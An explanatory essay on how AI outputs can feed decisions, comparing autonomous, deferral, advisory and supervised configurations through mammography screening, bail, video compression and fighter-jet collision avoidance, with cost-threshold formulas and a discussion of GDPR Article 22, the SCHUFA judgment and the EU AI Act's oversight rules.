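# Human-AI configurations: deciding alone, deferring to an expert, or giving an opinion

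## The ways an AI output can feed a decision

A human-AI configuration specifies what an AI system does and what a person does in reaching one kind of decision. In one configuration, a bank's software blocks suspicious card payments on its own. In another, a hospital's software marks a spot on a scan and a doctor decides what to do about it. The software may work in much the same way in both, but the configurations differ in who looks at the individual case, who decides it, and what happens when the person involved does nothing.

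The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes in Appendix C of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide released on 26 January 2023, that human-AI configurations "can span from fully autonomous to fully manual". An AI system can make decisions by itself, defer them to a human expert, or give a human decision maker an additional opinion. Some systems, such as a model that improves video compression, may need no human oversight, while others specifically require it. The passage is part of a list of issues that "merit further consideration and research", and it contains no rule for choosing a configuration. NIST gives a little more guidance in *Map*, the companion playbook's chapter on understanding a system's context, where it suggests that organisations identify whether an application will support or replace human decision making and document who is responsible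 for overseeing it.

In December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence". The US bank regulator OCC (2026) explains in a guide for its examiners that the federal government now uses this term for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence.

A configuration applies to a single decision, so one product can contain several configurations. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe a car that waits for the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. One therefore has to assess the car's autonomy separately for the lane change, the route and the braking.

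### One mammogram, six arrangements

A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts of a woman who has no symptoms. Afterward, she receives either a letter with a normal result or a recall for further tests. Suppose one such image shows a faint density, and an AI, if the clinic uses one, estimates a 2% probability of cancer. The table defines the arrangements a clinic could use to handle this image. The first four rows cover NIST's range, and the last two are common variants.

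| Configuration | Who looks at the individual case | Who decides | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual decision | A person | That person | The case waits |
| Autonomous decision | No person; only the AI processes it | The AI | The AI's decision takes effect |
| Deferral | A human expert, after the system passes the case on | The expert | The case waits |
| Advisory opinion | A person, who also sees the AI output | That person | The case waits |
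| Automation with a supervisor | A supervisor, if he or she chooses to | The AI, unless the supervisor steps in | The AI's decision takes effect |
| Independent readings | A person, who does not see the AI output | A rule that compares the two answers, with a further person where they differ | The case waits |

Without AI, a radiologist compares the woman's image with her earlier ones and decides. If the radiologist falls behind, the image waits in a queue. The delay is bad for the woman, but the clinic can at least see it.

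For an AI to decide autonomously, somebody must set a cut-off in advance. If the clinic chose 3%, the AI sends a normal letter to everyone below that figure and a recall to everyone above it. The woman with the faint density gets a normal letter, and no radiologist has opened her image. Someone picked the 3%, and someone may review a sample of cleared images each month, but neither activity can change the letter she receives. Baum and Laux count both as kinds of human control. They call setting limits beforehand "anticipatory" and reviewing afterwards "asynchronous".

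If the cut-off is lowered to 0.5% and the system passes any image above it to a radiologist instead of issuing a recall, the AI is deferring. It gives up the decision altogether, and the radiologist reads the case as if it had arrived in the ordinary way. The hand-over can happen at two points. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has one component that assigns a task to an expert in place of the AI, and another that calls in an expert after inspecting the AI's output. Both kinds of hand-over have to be built into the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that a system will hand over unusual cases. A system with no explicit mechanism for stopping can register high uncertainty and carry on regardless.

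An AI that defers some cases to an expert nearly always decides the others alone, a combination called selective automation. If a clinic's AI refers difficult mammograms to a radiologist, for example, no radiologist looks at the rest. Descriptions of such systems tend to focus on the cases that people see, although most of the cases, and some of the missed cancers, will be among those that people don't see.

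An advisory opinion leaves every image with the radiologist and shows the AI's 2% score beside it. She may agree, disagree or ignore it. Although she formally makes every decision, in practice her answer may follow the score. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. Police in Durham, England, had a similar arrangement from 2017, with a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending and officers who kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation. The officers frequently followed the tool. When people rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the decision is automated and to oversee the system accordingly. That seems right as a working rule, though it means that nobody can identify the configuration from the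 design documents alone.

Automation with a supervisor reverses the default, so the AI's output takes effect unless a person intervenes. The AI prepares the day's normal letters, and a radiologist can pull any of them before they go out at six o'clock. If she is called away, the woman with the faint density gets a letter saying her result is normal. The arrangement depends on the supervisor having a real chance to intervene. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and client advisers had the authority to override it. According to the EDPS, they also had excessive workloads, too little training and, in some offices, managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides. Human review that exists on paper but cannot or does not change outcomes is called nominal review, and it can occur in any configuration that includes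 a person.

For independent readings, the radiologist reads the image without seeing the AI's score, and the AI processes the image separately. If both answers are "normal", the clinic sends a letter saying so. If the radiologist wants a recall and the AI output falls below its cut-off, a second radiologist decides. Many European screening programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram, and Swedish researchers have tried an AI in place of one of them. A clinic that recalls whenever either answer is "recall" will find more cancers and alarm more healthy women than one that requires both answers to be "recall".

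Some notation makes the differences exact. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, write $f$ for the function that turns a case $x$ into the machine's answer, and $h$ for the person's answer, which depends on the case and on $z$, the expertise that only the person has. With small additions to their notation, the final decision $d$ is:

- deferral: $d = f(x)$ or $d = h(x, z)$, where a routing rule picks one of the two for each case;
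- advisory opinion: $d = h(x, z, f(x))$;
- independent readings: $d = g(f(x), h(x, z))$, where $g$ is the comparison rule.

When an AI gives an opinion, its output becomes an input to the person's decision. Seeing an AI's score can change how a radiologist reads an image, so a clinic cannot work out how the two will perform together from separate tests of each. If they read the images independently, the clinic can estimate their combined performance much more accurately from those tests, provided it knows how often both err on the same images.

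Researchers who design these systems divide them roughly as NIST does. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) lists an AI that predicts alone, one that defers to experts and one that makes a joint decision with them. The joint decision is a broader category than NIST's "additional opinion", because a formula can produce it by merging two predictions, without a person making the final decision.

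### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the literature, and most company policy, describes these arrangements by saying that a person is "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". Writers use these phrases inconsistently.

Baum and Laux give the clearest definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop". A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. The last column of the table above helps tell the two apart, because a person is in the loop if the case waits until they act, and at most on the loop if the decision goes ahead without them. "Out of the loop" usually means that nobody can intervene in the individual case, as with the 3% cut-off.

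By this test, a clerk who must click "approve" on every case is in the loop, even if the clerk reads none of them. Baum and Laux accept this and conclude that being in the loop describes how the process runs and does not guarantee oversight. A supervisor on the loop with time, training and the authority to act may protect people better than a clerk in the loop.

Other writers distinguish "in the loop" from "on the loop" differently. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, the expert in the loop does the task instead of the AI, while the expert on the loop reviews and possibly corrects the AI's output. A radiologist who has to sign off every AI reading would therefore be on the loop by this definition but in the loop for Baum and Laux. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a survey study of public attitudes, uses a third criterion, which is whether the person keeps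 primary authority over the decision or supervises an AI that has it. "Out of the loop" also has a psychological meaning. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris used it in 1995 for the problem that people who only monitor an automated process lose track of what it is doing and struggle to take over.

The ambiguity matters in practice. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners, who agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is today's default. Many expected a move to humans on the loop, and one, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. On Baum and Laux's definitions, the move is a large change because a missed review would no longer hold up a decision. On the survey study's definitions, it transfers authority to the AI. A company that writes "human in the loop" into a policy should also specify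 whether a decision waits when no one is available to review it.

### Levels of automation

In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked these arrangements in ten levels. At level 1 the person does all the deciding. At levels 2 to 4 the computer works out options and suggests one or more. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first. It always tells the person afterwards at level 7, does so only if asked at level 8, and decides whether to tell the person at level 9. At level 10 it acts without involving the person.

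The scale is still handy for saying "more" or "less", but it handles differences of kind badly. Baum and Laux point to the step from level 5 to level 6, which looks like any other step but replaces human approval with a human veto. Deferral fits no single level, because a system that clears 90% of mammograms and hands over the rest operates near the top of the scale for some women and at the bottom for others.

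In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed a different weakness by splitting a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting on the decision), each with its own level of automation. In a breast-screening clinic, for example, software might score every mammogram, a radiologist decide without any recommendation whether to recall the woman, and a computer post the letters. Analysis and action would then be almost wholly automatic, and the decision would be manual. A single number for the whole clinic would be a meaningless average, and it would hide how the recall decision, which matters most to the woman, is made.

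An AI tool can do a great deal of analysis and still leave the choice of treatment open. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied how doctors in intensive care treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Most AI tools for sepsis treatment recommend a plan as a second opinion, and hospitals have adopted none of the tools the researchers reviewed. The researchers built interfaces from eight kinds of AI information, including several that recommend nothing, such as unusual features of the patient or what other clinicians did in similar cases. When 25 physicians thought aloud over difficult cases, such cues helped some of them resolve contradictions or consider alternatives.

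A system can also have the opposite profile, acting a lot on little analysis, and this may be the more dangerous one. The OCC tells bank examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

Automatic analysis can still influence a decision that a person makes. Software that selects which features to display determines what counts as relevant before the person decides. Baum and Laux give the extreme example of a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an AI-generated overlay. The surgeon makes every cut but has no independent view to check the overlay against.

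### Calibrated confidence and the two kinds of error

Cut-offs such as 3% and 0.5% make sense only if the AI's percentages mean what they appear to mean. Confidence is calibrated when stated probabilities match how often the AI is right, so that of all the answers it marks as 80% certain, 80% are correct. For a probability of cancer, the condition is

$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p.$$

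Take 10,000 mammograms and, to keep the sums small, an AI that gives only three different scores. The figures are invented.

| Stated probability of cancer | Mammograms | Cancers, if the AI is calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 |
| 2% | 900 | 18 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 |

The woman with the faint density is one of the 900. Her 2% means that 18 women in her group have cancer, but it doesn't show whether she is one of them.

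If the AI decides alone with a cut-off of 3%, it recalls the 100 women in the bottom row, including 60 who have no cancer (false positives). It sends normal letters to the other 9,900, including 27 who do have cancer (false negatives, or misses). For the same AI, moving the cut-off to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Lowering it to 0.5% cuts the misses from 27 to 9 but raises the false positives from 60 to 942.

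Deferring to a radiologist changes the trade-off between false alarms and missed cancers. With the cut-off at 0.5%, a radiologist reads the images of the 1,000 women above it instead of all of them being recalled automatically. She can dismiss most of the 942 false alarms, but she will also miss some of the 58 cancers. The 9 cancers below the cut-off never reach her, though she might have missed several of those too, so it would be unfair to attribute all nine misses to the AI.

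Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether an AI's output is useful for a decision. A machine that sent all 10,000 women a normal letter would be right 99.33% of the time and miss all 67 cancers. Calibration does not guarantee usefulness either. An AI that gave every image a score of 0.67% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be the same for women with cancer and women without it. A good score has to be calibrated and also separate these two groups.

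Calibration matters most when a cut-off is applied without anyone checking the score. The EDPS wants systems to show confidence scores so that operators can judge how far to rely on an output, and a radiologist who sees a badly calibrated score can at least compare it with the image. Suppose instead that the clinic relies on a cut-off, and the true rate of cancer in the top row is 0.3% rather than 0.1%. The AI still ranks the three groups correctly and the same letters go out, but the clinic misses 27 cancers among those 9,000 women instead of the 9 it expected. It may not find out until some of the women come back with symptoms.

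## Describing the decision: stakes, time, reversibility and the cost of review

A clinic that lowers its cut-off from 3% to 0.5% accepts 882 more false alarms to catch 18 more cancers. Whoever sets the cut-off has judged how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody wrote that judgement down. Choosing a configuration takes the same kind of judgement, and it helps to describe the decision first. Six questions cover most of what matters.

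- What does each kind of error cost, and who pays? A bank that blocks a genuine payment annoys a customer, while a bank that lets a fraudulent one through may lose the money.
- Can anyone undo the error? The bank can unblock a card in minutes. Nobody can give back a month in jail.
- How soon does the error show? A customer at a till notices a blocked card at once, but a missed cancer may stay hidden for years.
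- How many cases arrive? At five minutes each, 100,000 cases a day would keep more than a thousand full-time reviewers busy.
- How much time is there? Some decisions can wait a week, and others have to take effect before a person could read a sentence.
- What does the person know that the AI does not? A doctor may have examined the patient. A clerk may see only the form that the software has already processed.

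In its playbook, NIST suggests that organisations look for alternatives that use no AI and set in advance the level of risk above which they will not deploy a system. If the risks are too hard to map, an organisation may decide not to go ahead with the system.

### A threshold for review

Some of the answers fit into a short formula. Let $p$ be the probability that the AI is right on a case, $h$ the probability that the person is right on it, $L$ the cost of an error, and $c$ the cost of having the person review the case, including any cost of delay. If the AI decides alone, the expected cost is $(1-p)L$. If the person decides, it is $(1-h)L + c$. Review therefore pays when

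$$(1-p)L > (1-h)L + c,$$

and dividing by $L$ and rearranging gives

$$p < h - \frac{c}{L}.$$

A review covers its cost only if it raises accuracy by at least $c/L$. If a person is right 95% of the time and a review costs $5, the thresholds are as follows.

| Cost of an error | $c/L$ | Review pays when $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 | 0.945 |
| $50 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| $5 | 1 | −0.05, so never |

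In the bottom row, even a perfect reviewer correcting an AI that was certain to be wrong would only break even.

The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits with the cost-based model of a classifier that may decline to answer. In Chow's model, declining has a fixed cost, whatever happens to the case afterwards. Setting $h = 1$ in the formula above gives his rule of declining when $p$ is below $1 - c/L$.

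*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. For example, suppose an error costs $50 and an overconfident AI reports 90% confidence on cases where it is right 80% of the time. Because 0.90 is above the threshold of 0.85, the AI decides these cases alone, at an expected cost of $10 each, when review would have cost $7.50.

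The person's accuracy is just as easy to misjudge. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time overall may do much worse on blurred images or contradictory forms, which are often hard for the AI too. If $h$ falls to 0.80 on those cases, the threshold for a $50 error falls from 0.85 to 0.70, and many reviews that looked worthwhile are not. An organisation has to measure both $p$ and $h$ on the kind of case in question. If the person will see the AI's answer before deciding, they also have to see it when the organisation measures $h$.

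The cost of an error depends on how easily it can be reversed and how soon someone notices it. If a benefits agency wrongly stops a payment of $40 a day, the claimant loses $80 if the agency finds the mistake after two days, and $2,400 if it takes two months. The cost also depends on whose losses are counted. An agency that counts only the $50 of staff time needed to correct a mistake gets a threshold of 0.85, and will let an AI that is right 90% of the time decide alone. If the mistake also costs the claimant $950 in late fees and borrowing, the threshold rises to 0.945 and the same case should go to a person.

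### When a reviewer's knowledge can change the outcome

A single $L$ also hides the difference between the two kinds of error, which affects how much a reviewer's knowledge is worth. Suppose a bank's AI estimates a 2% chance that a $190 payment is fraudulent, and blocking a genuine payment costs the bank $10. Letting the payment through has an expected cost of $3.80 and blocking it $9.80, so the AI lets it through. Now suppose an analyst who checked the account would raise the chance of fraud to 8% one time in five and lower it to 0.5% otherwise. At 8%, blocking has an expected cost of $9.20 and letting the payment through $15.20, so her finding changes the decision and saves $6. This happens one time in five, so asking her is worth $1.20.

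If the payment is $90 instead, asking her is worth nothing, though she knows just as much. Even at 8%, letting it through costs $7.20 on average and blocking it costs $9.20, so the bank would let it through whatever she found.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove the general version and check the proof by computer. Write $s$ for what the person finds and $a_0$ for the action the AI would take alone. Then

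$$\text{value of asking} = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{cost}(a_0 \mid s) - \min_a \text{cost}(a \mid s)\big].$$

The difference inside the brackets is zero unless the finding makes some other action better than $a_0$. Review pays when the average exceeds $c$.

They then tried this on 500 chest X-rays, pairing an AI classifier with each of five radiologists on five conditions, which made 25 pairs. Within each pair, they compared how much the radiologist's reading of an image improved the AI's prediction with how much value it had for the decision. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, the two were correlated across images (0.48 on average). When a miss was weighted five times as heavily as a false alarm, the correlation disappeared. When a false alarm was weighted five times as heavily as a miss, the AI would act only if the probability of disease was above five-sixths, and few images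 were near that threshold. In 18 of the 25 pairs, the radiologist's reading had no estimated value for any image. Even among the 10% of images where the radiologist and AI disagreed most, the reading had no estimated value for 97%.

The percentages would differ in a hospital, because the researchers picked these cost ratios to test the theory and counted an answer as right if it agreed with the majority of the other four radiologists. But sending a person the cases on which she disagrees most with the AI can still waste her time if the action would be the same either way.

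### A frame of video and a bail hearing

Video compression is NIST's example of a system that may need no human oversight, and its stakes, time, reversibility and cost of review all favour automation. In 2022 DeepMind adapted MuZero, a program that had mastered chess and Go, to compress YouTube videos in a format called VP9. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) explains that the program sets one whole number between 0 and 255 for each frame. A low number keeps more detail and uses more data. The aim is the best picture that fits a target size, so data used for a person talking in the first half of a clip is not available for the football in the second half.

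Software can measure the result without a viewer. The main score, PSNR, compares each compressed pixel with the original:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{255^2}{\text{mean squared error}}\right).$$

During training, the software scored each attempt to compress a video as a win or a loss by comparing its size, and then its PSNR, with a running average of earlier attempts. On 3,062 five-second test clips, the better of two versions needed 6.28% less data than VP9's standard method for the same PSNR. It exceeded the target size on 16% of videos, compared with 64% for the standard method. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average 4% reduction in data on part of YouTube's live traffic. Zhernov told Fortune (2022) that the system was already in use on most of the site's videos.

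A person checking individual frames could add nothing useful. A ten-minute video at 30 frames a second needs 18,000 of these settings, and the effect of each one depends on the frames that follow. Five seconds of a reviewer's time at $20 an hour costs about three cents, surely more than a slightly blurred frame costs anyone, so the threshold is below zero. A bad setting shows up in the score immediately, and anyone who still has the original video can compress it again. MuZero replaced an automatic rule, so it did not take over a human job.

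People still had to choose the score. The program had learned to improve PSNR, and only part of its gain carried over to VMAF, a measure designed to track what viewers perceive, where the saving was 1.88% instead of 6.28%. Human attention is very useful in this system when someone is deciding what counts as a good picture, but adds almost nothing once the frames start to arrive.

For a bail decision, the answers to these questions are nearly the opposite. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If she wrongly detains the defendant, he may lose his job or home, and if she wrongly releases him, he may harm someone. There are far fewer bail cases than video frames, and there is usually time for a hearing. The defendant can then explain a missed court date that the record may list only as a failure to appear. NIST warns that turning complex human behaviour into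 numbers can remove necessary context.

With losses this large, $c/L$ is close to zero, so review is worthwhile whenever the judge is even slightly more accurate than the AI. It is hard to tell whether she is. If a released defendant fails to appear, the release was a mistake, but nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come back. Mistaken detentions are therefore nearly invisible, for both judges and AI systems. The judge may well be less accurate than the AI. The case for keeping her rests partly on what she can learn at the hearing and partly on considerations that the formula leaves out.

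A decision on a benefit claim is only partly reversible. An agency can overturn a wrongful refusal and pay what it owes, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. A caseworker reviewing the claim can phone the claimant to ask about an odd deposit, if the agency gives her time. If she sees only the same fields as the software, her review will add much less.

### High stakes and no time

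High stakes can justify a human decision that improves accuracy only slightly, but they don't justify handing the decision to someone who is more likely to get it wrong. As $L$ grows, $c/L$ shrinks towards zero, so the threshold rises towards $h$ but never goes above it. The threshold formula therefore supports a weaker claim than the common assumption that higher stakes strengthen the case for a human decision.

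Fighter aircraft provide the clearest example. *Point of Recovery*, a US Air Force magazine article by Shapiro, describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during a turn of more than 8 G, or eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground. His instructor, in another jet, could only shout at him over the radio. The aircraft then rolled upright and climbed on its own.

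The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, had taken over. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 G and returns control to the pilot. An unconscious pilot has an $h$ of zero, so no value of $L$ could justify waiting for him.

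Engineers had tried warning systems, which left the decision with the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains why these were not enough. Warning systems produce false alarms, which make pilots trust them less, and they depend on the pilot to recognise the danger and fly the right manoeuvre, which a disoriented or unconscious pilot cannot do. False alarms are also a problem in small civilian aircraft. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a contractors' study that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored, notes that pilots often ignore or switch off warning systems that go off too readily.

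The Air Force nearly missed this because it had described the problem badly. Auto GCAS worked by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of a faulty reading of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, noticed that the accident figures didn't include flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all.

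Automating this decision still left much to the pilot. The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second not to interfere with the pilot, and their third to prevent collisions. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, from the FAA VAIL Project, explains that the system does nothing if it cannot verify its sensor readings. To find out what counts as interference, test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own limit and rated their anxiety. Engineers used the results to define a "nuisance budget", the time from when pilots no longer regard a take-over as a nuisance until the last moment when the hardest pull-up would still clear the ground. Pilots can turn the system off. Lyons and colleagues also point to the risk that pilots who trust the system too much will fly more recklessly.

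Automatic ground collision avoidance is designed to prevent a kind of crash that caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Its record looks strong, though the evidence comes largely from organisations that build or promote the technology. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. In testing that ended in 2010, the system flew 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure.

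Engineers can repeat those tests, flying an aircraft at the ground to see whether it pulls up in time, and nobody disputes that it should. But a court deciding bail can't rerun a detention to see what the defendant would have done if released, and people disagree about how much risk to the public justifies jailing someone.

When two airliners are on course to collide, a system called TCAS gives the pilots instructions to climb or descend. SESAR JU, a European partnership for air traffic research, found that pilots often do not respond exactly as intended, which reduces the safety benefit. Airbus has certified a version for some of its aircraft in which the autopilot carries out the instructions.

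### What the cost rule leaves out

The formula adds up costs across everyone, so a small saving on many cases can outweigh a serious wrong to one person. Rights are meant to prevent this. A person with a right to a hearing keeps that right even if the hearing costs more than it saves. Some laws require human involvement on similar grounds.

Accountability is also missing from this description of the decision. A claimant's lawyer can ask a caseworker why she refused a claim, but when software refuses it, responsibility may be spread among the supplier, the manager who set the cut-off and the official who bought the system. NIST suggests recording whether the person responsible for an AI's decisions knows the system's intended uses and limitations. Putting a reviewer's name on each case is a poor substitute for accountability if she had only thirty seconds to look at it.

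People also need a chance to contest a decision. An agency could let the AI decide and have staff review only the refusals that people appeal, which is much cheaper than reviewing every claim. But appeals work only if claimants know about the decision, understand the reasons for it and have the energy to fight it. Some errors also give people no reason to appeal. A woman whose cancer was missed won't appeal a letter saying her result was normal, and an overpaid claimant has no reason to appeal, at least until the agency asks for the money back.

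Lastly, the formula takes one case at a time, so it omits how errors are related across cases. Imagine an AI that processes 100,000 benefit claims a month and gets 1% of them wrong, with each error costing $5. By the rule, a $5 review is never worthwhile. That may be right if the 1,000 errors are scattered at random. But suppose they all come from one fault, which miscounts the income of people with two part-time jobs. The same people then lose money every month, and for some of them the losses will add up to missed rent. A thousand caseworkers would also make mistakes, but they probably wouldn't all make the same one.

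Reviewing each case is still the wrong remedy, since it would cost $500,000 a month to prevent $5,000 of errors. Checking a random sample of 300 claims would cost $1,500 and turn up about three errors on average. If they all involved people with two jobs, someone could find the fault and fix it for everyone.

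## What the law requires a person to decide

The law may require a benefits agency to have a person review every claim, even if the agency calculates that this costs a hundred times what it saves. Most laws attach duties to decisions that no person made, or to systems that could do serious harm, without naming configurations, so an organisation has to work out which configurations it can still use.

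### Article 22 and a refused loan

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions about people since 2018. Its Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's two examples, given in its preamble, are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

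An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a national or EU law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The authorising law must include safeguards. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an employee who reviews an automated decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. If the employee simply approves the result, the decision still counts as "solely" automated. The case is harder when one company does the calculating and another makes the decision.

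The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on that arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and passes the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, she appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

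The CJEU held that SCHUFA's score was itself a decision under Article 22 because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The article applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score significantly affected OQ.

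The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to give OQ the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires for people who face automated decisions. The bank might have to, but it generally wouldn't have the information. Splitting a decision between two companies could therefore leave the applicant without an explanation.

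According to the CJEU, Article 22 is a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception covers it. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant section regulated how companies use a score but not how they calculate it.

### Systems labelled advisory

On paper, SCHUFA's score was an advisory opinion. The lender could weigh it against anything else it knew, and made the formal decision. After the judgment, a company cannot stay outside Article 22 just by describing an output as advisory, and has to know what its staff do with it.

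Two lenders might each receive low scores for 1,000 applicants a year. Staff at the first refuse 980 of them. Staff at the second look at payslips and rent records and refuse 600. The score looks like a decision at the first lender and like advice at the second, even if both use the same software and job descriptions. The CJEU set no percentage, so a lender that refused 850 would have to guess how its score would be classed. The ruling rests on a factual finding about how lenders behaved, and a different finding could have led to a different result (commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023).

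A high rate of agreement is an unreliable test, because a careful loan officer who studies every file will agree with a very accurate score nearly every time. On a literal reading of the judgment, the score may still count as a decision, since it determines who gets a loan. To show that her own work matters, the lender would need to know what she would have decided without seeing the score.

It is also unclear how far the ruling applies within a single organisation. The judges worried about a gap in protection because SCHUFA held the information while the bank dealt with the applicant. A hospital that both runs an AI and treats the patient has no such gap, because it can explain both steps, or at least can be made to. The argument about strong reliance still applies, however, so such a hospital or agency would be safest to assume that Article 22 applies if its staff nearly always follow the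 AI's output.

EU lawmakers are rewriting parts of the GDPR, and Article 22 has been one of the disputed passages. The European Commission's proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would have changed the article's structure. The EU's data protection bodies wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, seem to have agreed. The digital rights network EDRi noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the structural changes appeared to have been dropped from the Council's text.

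A Council note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a smaller change that would keep the prohibition but clarify when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading of today's text, a bank that could employ loan officers has trouble arguing that it needs software to decide. Under the April draft, the bank would not have to show that only software could make the decision, which would give lenders more room to automate. Applicants could still ask for a person to get involved afterwards.

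None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) from the German news site KIberblick, and any line of the text could change before the two sides agree.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Under the GDPR, it matters whether a person took part in a decision. The EU's AI Act has more detail on what that person needs to be useful. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which do not include programs that compress video. The National Law Review's list of high-risk systems includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, along with AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

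Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, suppliers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Imagine a recruiter in charge of software that ranks job applicants. The system has to reach her employer in a form that enables her to do the following:

- understand what the software can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice, say, that it has stopped shortlisting anyone over fifty;
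- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly, so that she knows whether "70" is a probability, a rank or a test score;
- decide not to use the software in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it, with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

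The article does not oblige her to use these abilities on every applicant, and it does not require a human to approve each case. It requires oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and context. A supervisor on the loop, who watches the rankings and steps in when something looks wrong, could satisfy it. A system that rejects some applicants on its own might also satisfy it, provided someone can monitor and reverse those rejections. Article 22 of the GDPR would then apply as well.

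The law fixes the configuration only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each verify it separately. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of the technology, if they consider two checks disproportionate.

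The article's wording on automation bias singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which organisations tend to describe as safe because a person decides. It requires only that the overseer be able "to remain aware" of the bias. A radiologist can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong score, and experiments on overreliance give good reason to expect that some will.

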